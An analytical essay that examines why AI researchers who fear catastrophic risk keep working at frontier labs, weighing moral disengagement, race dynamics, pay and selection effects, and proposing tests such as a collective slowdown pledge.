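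Neither man gave a probability of catastrophe, but the puzzle is about people like them. The journalist Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that AI's leading figures sound as if they are begging the world to make them brake but, judging by their work, are "pressing down on the accelerator with every fiber of their being". There are at least six possible explanations, and several could be true of the same person.

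### Moral disengagement

Researchers who would normally think it wrong to endanger everyone may have reinterpreted their work so that they no longer condemn themselves for it. They may keep that interpretation because it brings relief.

The best evidence for moral disengagement is that people who work on AI do use the arguments Bandura describes. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao wrote, in a reply to the forum essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, that "people absolutely do argue" that someone else would do the work if they didn't, and that another company would carry on if OpenAI stopped. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that some did little about its responsible use because they believed other teams were handling it. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have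 already approved this". *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), another interview study, found that many participants regarded moral questions as already solved or outside the scope of technical work.

Both interview studies are weak evidence about extinction risk. Also, someone who thinks morality is not part of her job may never have had a moral standard that the work violates.

The main objection to moral disengagement as an explanation is that it should relieve guilt, yet the researchers who speak up sound uneasy. Someone who wishes his own work were harder hasn't found much relief. The theory might fit quieter colleagues better, but no published study appears to have given a moral disengagement questionnaire to the staff of a leading AI company. The questionnaire by Fida and colleagues, which asks workers about their employer, would suit these staff better than the general one by Moore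 and colleagues, which could miss a researcher who is scrupulous in everything but her choice of work.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90% chance of doing enormous good. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that the most likely outcomes are good, though the risk of catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. Vie McCoy of OpenAI also signed, but told people who want faster progress that they were all "on the side of eliminating death and disease".

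Suppose a 40-year-old researcher expects to live another 40 years. She thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing her soon and will otherwise lengthen her life by g years. Her life expectancy rises if 0.9 × g is more than 0.1 × 40, so g only has to exceed about four and a half years. If she expects AI to cure cancer and slow aging, the gamble looks good to her even if she hasn't deceived herself about the odds.

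Reasoning like this could explain why, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned risks of about 10 to 25% and continued building. Racing against competitors or pursuing profit could also explain it.

The calculation also leaves out the option of building the same technology more slowly. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could have prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, provided it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The case for waiting is stronger if future generations count. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety research needs time at each stage of AI development, even if AI systems do most of that research.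 The expected benefits may justify building AI eventually, but they justify building it fast only if an extra year would do almost nothing for safety. Clyde wants a slowdown soon, so he presumably thinks extra time would improve safety by more than that.

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he imagines experts disagreeing as sharply about whether a bridge will collapse as they do about AI. He writes that the bridge would be closed immediately, however much it improved commutes. The 40-year-old researcher may be willing to risk her own life for a longer one, but she is also risking the lives of eight billion other people, many of whom would refuse.

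### Careful people at the frontier

Some researchers think advanced AI is coming whatever they do, and that it will go better if careful people build it first. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies* describes how this might work. A leading company can use its influence to argue for good policies. It can also adopt cheap safety measures that a less careful company wouldn't bother with, and so show everyone else that the measures are cheap.

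The events of September 12, 2026 support the claim about influence. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who heads the rival company SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. An essay by an outsider would probably not have had this effect. But the four men gave up little by agreeing, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

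A company that starts out careful may become less so. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. A company may need to give up some precautions to keep its lead, but doing so weakens the case for wanting it in the lead.

The same forum commenter thinks it may be sensible to help a company that will use its power well, but worries that "so many people in so many different AI companies" believe they work for one. If the staff of five companies each believe theirs is the most careful, at least four of the groups are wrong. A researcher with no other evidence should give her own company a one-in-five chance of being the most careful.

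### The race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by making the selfish choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had made it.

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or speed up. Each company values the future at 100 if the two finish level, 150 if it finishes ahead and 40 if it finishes behind. Both value a catastrophe at 0. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 20% if only one speeds up and 30% if both do. If both slow down, each company's expected value is 0.95 × 100 = 95. The expected values for the other cases are calculated the same way.

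| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 95, B 95 | A 32, B 120 |
| **A speeds up** | A 120, B 32 | A 70, B 70 |

A does better by speeding up, whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 120 instead of 95, and if B speeds up, A gets 70 instead of 32. B reasons the same way, so both speed up and get 70, though each would have got 95 if both had slowed down.

The best evidence that companies are in this position is that people at rival companies describe it in similar terms. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to the race and making a catastrophe much more likely.

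But the numbers in the table treat a catastrophe like a bankruptcy, in which the company ends up with nothing. *Irresponsible Companies* points out that for a company that cares only about money, the two really are equally bad. A risk-aware researcher presumably thinks that human extinction is far worse than her employer going bankrupt. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 and everything else stays the same, the table changes:

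| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 45, B 45 | A −168, B −80 |
| **A speeds up** | A −80, B −168 | A −230, B −230 |

Now each company does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. If B speeds up, A gets −168 by slowing down and −230 by speeding up. The dilemma has disappeared because A cares more about lowering the risk from 30% to 20% than about finishing behind.

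So a researcher who fears extinction can't defend speeding up just by pointing to the competition. She also has to believe that slowing down alone would hardly reduce the risk, or would even increase it by giving the lead to someone worse. With these numbers, A should slow down alone if that would bring the risk below about 26%, and otherwise speed up.

Amodei makes a claim of this kind about China. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than the lead American companies hold, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Even on this reasoning, American companies could slow down by as much as their lead. They also don't have to slow everything. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists halting particular categories of work until people are confident they are safe as one option.

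The race also explains companies' behavior better than their employees' behavior. If Clyde resigned, OpenAI would still be in the race, so to justify staying he would also need the replacement argument, that someone else would take his job.

### Pay, curiosity and status

An engineer can be frightened of AI and still gain personally by working on it. Suppose her work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which would give her a strong moral reason to quit. But her own chance of dying rises by only one in a million. If she values her life at $10 million, the added risk is equivalent to a $10 loss, which she earns back in a few minutes, so she would have almost no selfish reason to quit.

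leogao thinks that quite a few people at OpenAI, especially senior ones, are no longer motivated by money. Some want to achieve something great in machine learning, some like writing code, and some like being part of something important. leogao guesses that highly capable people who mainly want money leave after a few years to retire or start their own company.

Researchers who quit can lose their visa status as well as their salary. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere. Some of these people hold work visas that give them 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job.

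The explanation that researchers stay for the pay and interesting work fits uneasy researchers better than moral disengagement does, because a good job can be reason enough to stay even for someone who feels guilty about it. It doesn't explain why they chose this job, since people with their skills could find other interesting, well-paid work. It is also hard to refute. Nearly everyone who works is paid, including the safety researchers and regulators trying to reduce the danger, so a salary alone doesn't show why someone stays.

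### Selection

*Irresponsible Companies* argues that a company can take risks that almost none of its employees would knowingly accept, even if they are all decent people. It can do this, for example, by hiring people who sincerely underestimate the risk.

Suppose the true risk of a project is 10%, and ten candidates estimate it at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24%. Their estimates average 10%. But if only those who put the risk below 5% will take the job, the company ends up with three employees whose average estimate is 2.3%. None of them has changed their mind, made an excuse or ignored their conscience. An observer who interviewed them would find that all three sincerely think the work is safe.

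The essay also describes how a company might hire people who are shy about speaking up. It might replace anyone who objects, so that objecting seems pointless unless many people do it together. Or it might divide information between teams so that nobody has all the facts needed to recognize the danger. No one has to plan this, since companies may simply keep whatever practices help them grow.

leogao agrees about hiring. "Selective hiring is very real," leogao writes: many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. In leogao's view the vast majority of the company's staff don't take the risk of extinction seriously. leogao doubts that dividing information matters much yet, and thought people didn't really get fired for caring about the risk. But the comment seems to date from well before OpenAI dismissed three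 of its safety staff in October 2026, and it is one employee's impression of a company that was doubling in size every year.

One objection is that selection for low risk estimates explains why most employees aren't worried, but not why risk-aware researchers continue. Those researchers are worried by definition, so a company that filtered out everyone with a high estimate wouldn't employ them.

But companies can also select for other beliefs. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Thompson. A company with that reputation will attract people who think the danger is great and that careful people should be at the frontier, while people who share the fear but reject the conclusion will stay away. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* fit this pattern. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of July 28, compared with 3.3% at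 OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a count reproduced by thezvi. These figures are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which may have encouraged others to do so.

An employee who knows about selection has a reason to doubt her own view. If almost everyone who disagreed with her turned the job down, her colleagues' agreement is very weak evidence that she is right, and she should give more weight to what well-informed people outside the company think.

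### Several explanations at once

A hypothetical researcher takes a pretraining job at 24 because she loves the work. The company hires her partly because she already believes in its mission. She hears about its rivals every week and comes to think it would be useless for the company to slow down alone. At 30 she has a mortgage, shares and many friends in the office. When a former colleague asks whether she still thinks the work is right, she says the other companies are worse.

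A researcher who says she continues because of a race may be right about the race, and believing in it may also ease her conscience. Her belief can be true and still be an excuse if she would have held it whatever the evidence, though people sometimes argue as if it could only be one or the other.

We could test whether the race is her reason for hurrying by asking what she would do if it changed. Suppose her company's closest rival stops training for six months and lets inspectors confirm it. If the race was her reason, she should now want her own company to slow down. She might instead argue, perhaps sensibly, that the company must use the time to build a safer lead. But if she treats both the rival's speed and its pause as reasons to hurry, the race was probably never what kept her working.

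### Observations that would tell them apart

The explanations lead us to expect different things from the same people. The table gives rough predictions.

| Explanation | After joining or receiving shares | Offered a costly joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disengagement | Reasons for the work become more convincing without new evidence | Finds a new reason to continue |
| Benefits outweigh the risk | Views change only with evidence | Declines, unless delay would make AI much safer |
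| Careful people at the frontier | Views change with evidence about the company and its rivals | Accepts if less careful rivals stop too |
| Race | Views change with what rivals do | Accepts if everyone can check that the others have stopped |
| Pay, curiosity and status | Views may not change, but it becomes harder to leave | Accepts only if the personal cost is small |
| Selection | Little change, because the views came first | Declines if low estimates got people hired |

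Nobody seems to have published a study that asked the same researchers about the risk before and after they joined a leading company. Employees' shares could provide a natural test of the explanation from pay. If shares keep people in their jobs, resignations should rise soon after the shares vest and employees fully own them. If people also play down the danger to feel better about owning shares, they should sound more worried after they sell. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably owned their shares. This fits the explanation from pay, but they may also have resigned because of what they had learned about the company in that time.

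Field's survey provides a little evidence on whether insiders see the risk differently from comparable outsiders. People in industry agreed somewhat more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (3.50 against 3.09 on the five-point scale). But they agreed less that AGI is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18) and that safety work often wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). If they were playing down the danger to protect their consciences, we might expect all four answers to lean the same way. However, only about 18 respondents were from industry, so the differences could easily be due to chance, and few of those respondents are likely to have worked on the most advanced models.

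The heads of the companies don't give especially low estimates of the risk either. Their 10 to 25% is above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and around the mean, which was 16.2% according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. This counts against the idea that the people with the most at stake protect themselves by denying the risk. The comparison is rough because, as Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns, published estimates use different time horizons and definitions of doom.

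The most informative test would be to offer researchers a slowdown that required them to give something up. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which all signatories would stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading company signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The names would stay secret until enough people had signed, but a website would show the number of signatures at each company. The idea comes partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

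A pledge like this takes away the excuse that acting alone is useless, because nobody has to act alone. A researcher who says she keeps working only because of the race should be willing to sign. If she refuses, she may be protecting her salary or looking for a new excuse, but she may also doubt that researchers at a Chinese company would be free to sign, or suspect that signers elsewhere wouldn't really stop. The pledge is still only a proposal, so there are no results. *Pacing the Frontier* can't substitute for it as evidence because signing required so little of people.

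Companies have faced a version of this test. On September 12, David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies from competitors. In early December their leaders were still asking for rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one. Sacks's test is too crude, because a company trapped in a race would also wait for rules that bound everyone. But Amodei could impose such a pause on his own company, and by his argument it would be acceptable if the lead over China is longer than the pause.

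Another open question is whether researchers examine the race argument as carefully as other claims. People who train models routinely ask for controls and error bars, and they could also ask how far behind the rivals are, how anyone knows, and what would show that a rival was willing to cooperate. The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* show that they disagree about this. Alex Zhao of OpenAI considers an arms race with China the larger threat, while Michael Thiessen of Google writes that China "has indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance". A simple experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would give staff the same argument for racing, attributed either to their own company or to a competitor. If they found it much more convincing when it excused their own company, that would be evidence of moral disengagement.

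### The dispute over working at AI companies

People who share the same fear of AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it.

Critics argue that talented staff speed up the work and make the companies respectable. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* adds that the public may underestimate the danger because the people who know the technology best keep working on it. Even safety researchers may have less influence than they hoped. leogao writes that alignment projects get "a huge boost" if they improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. Researchers who joined to make superintelligence safe may therefore spend their time improving current products.

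Defenders reply that if everyone who worries stays away, only people who don't worry will make the decisions. This selection effect makes their argument a serious one. The public also listens to insiders, who learn things outsiders can't.

Coxon's resignation supports both sides. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110 million views, and the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Evan Hubinger backed it. Coxon got attention partly because he had left and partly because he had worked at both companies, while Hubinger's words carried weight because he was still at Anthropic. In The Next Web's reading, both men faced the argument that stopping would leave the most advanced AI work to whoever worries least, and only Hubinger found it a good enough reason to keep working. But their jobs also differed, since only Coxon's was to make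 the models more powerful.

The case for joining is therefore weakest for an ordinary capabilities researcher. She adds directly to the risk she fears and probably has little say over when the company slows down. If she stays to have influence, she should be able to name a decision she has changed or expects to change.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) argues that ethical guidelines for AI have achieved little because developers face a social dilemma and the guidelines give them no power to refuse unethical work. If so, reducing what developers lose by refusing would be an easier solution than urging each of them to be braver. That would help people who already want to refuse, but not those who have persuaded themselves that the work is fine or were hired because they thought so.

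### Is talk of extinction a distraction?

Other critics think the debate is about the wrong danger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI, including those from data centers and military uses. She finds the timing suspicious because the executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) similarly asks whether the proposed slowdown is "a safety pause or a strategic retreat".

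If the fear were only marketing, there would be no need to explain why people build what they fear. Coxon's resignation makes it hard to believe that everyone is pretending. Lennard argues that the distraction is convenient whatever the executives and their staff believe, and she is right that a sincere fear can still be useful to a company.

Through what Bandura calls advantageous comparison, an engineer could be fully aware of one danger and morally disengaged about another. Almost any other harm looks minor beside extinction, so an engineer who spends her days worrying about extinction may find it hard to care about the water a data center uses.

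The larger danger may still be real, and people may be able to attend to both. In her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic lists risks to jobs, democratic institutions and the environment alongside safety, and asks for binding regulation now. But the two concerns sometimes call for different laws. A 90-day pause between models would do nothing for people who live next to a data center. Limits on new data centers would help them and also slow the training of larger models.
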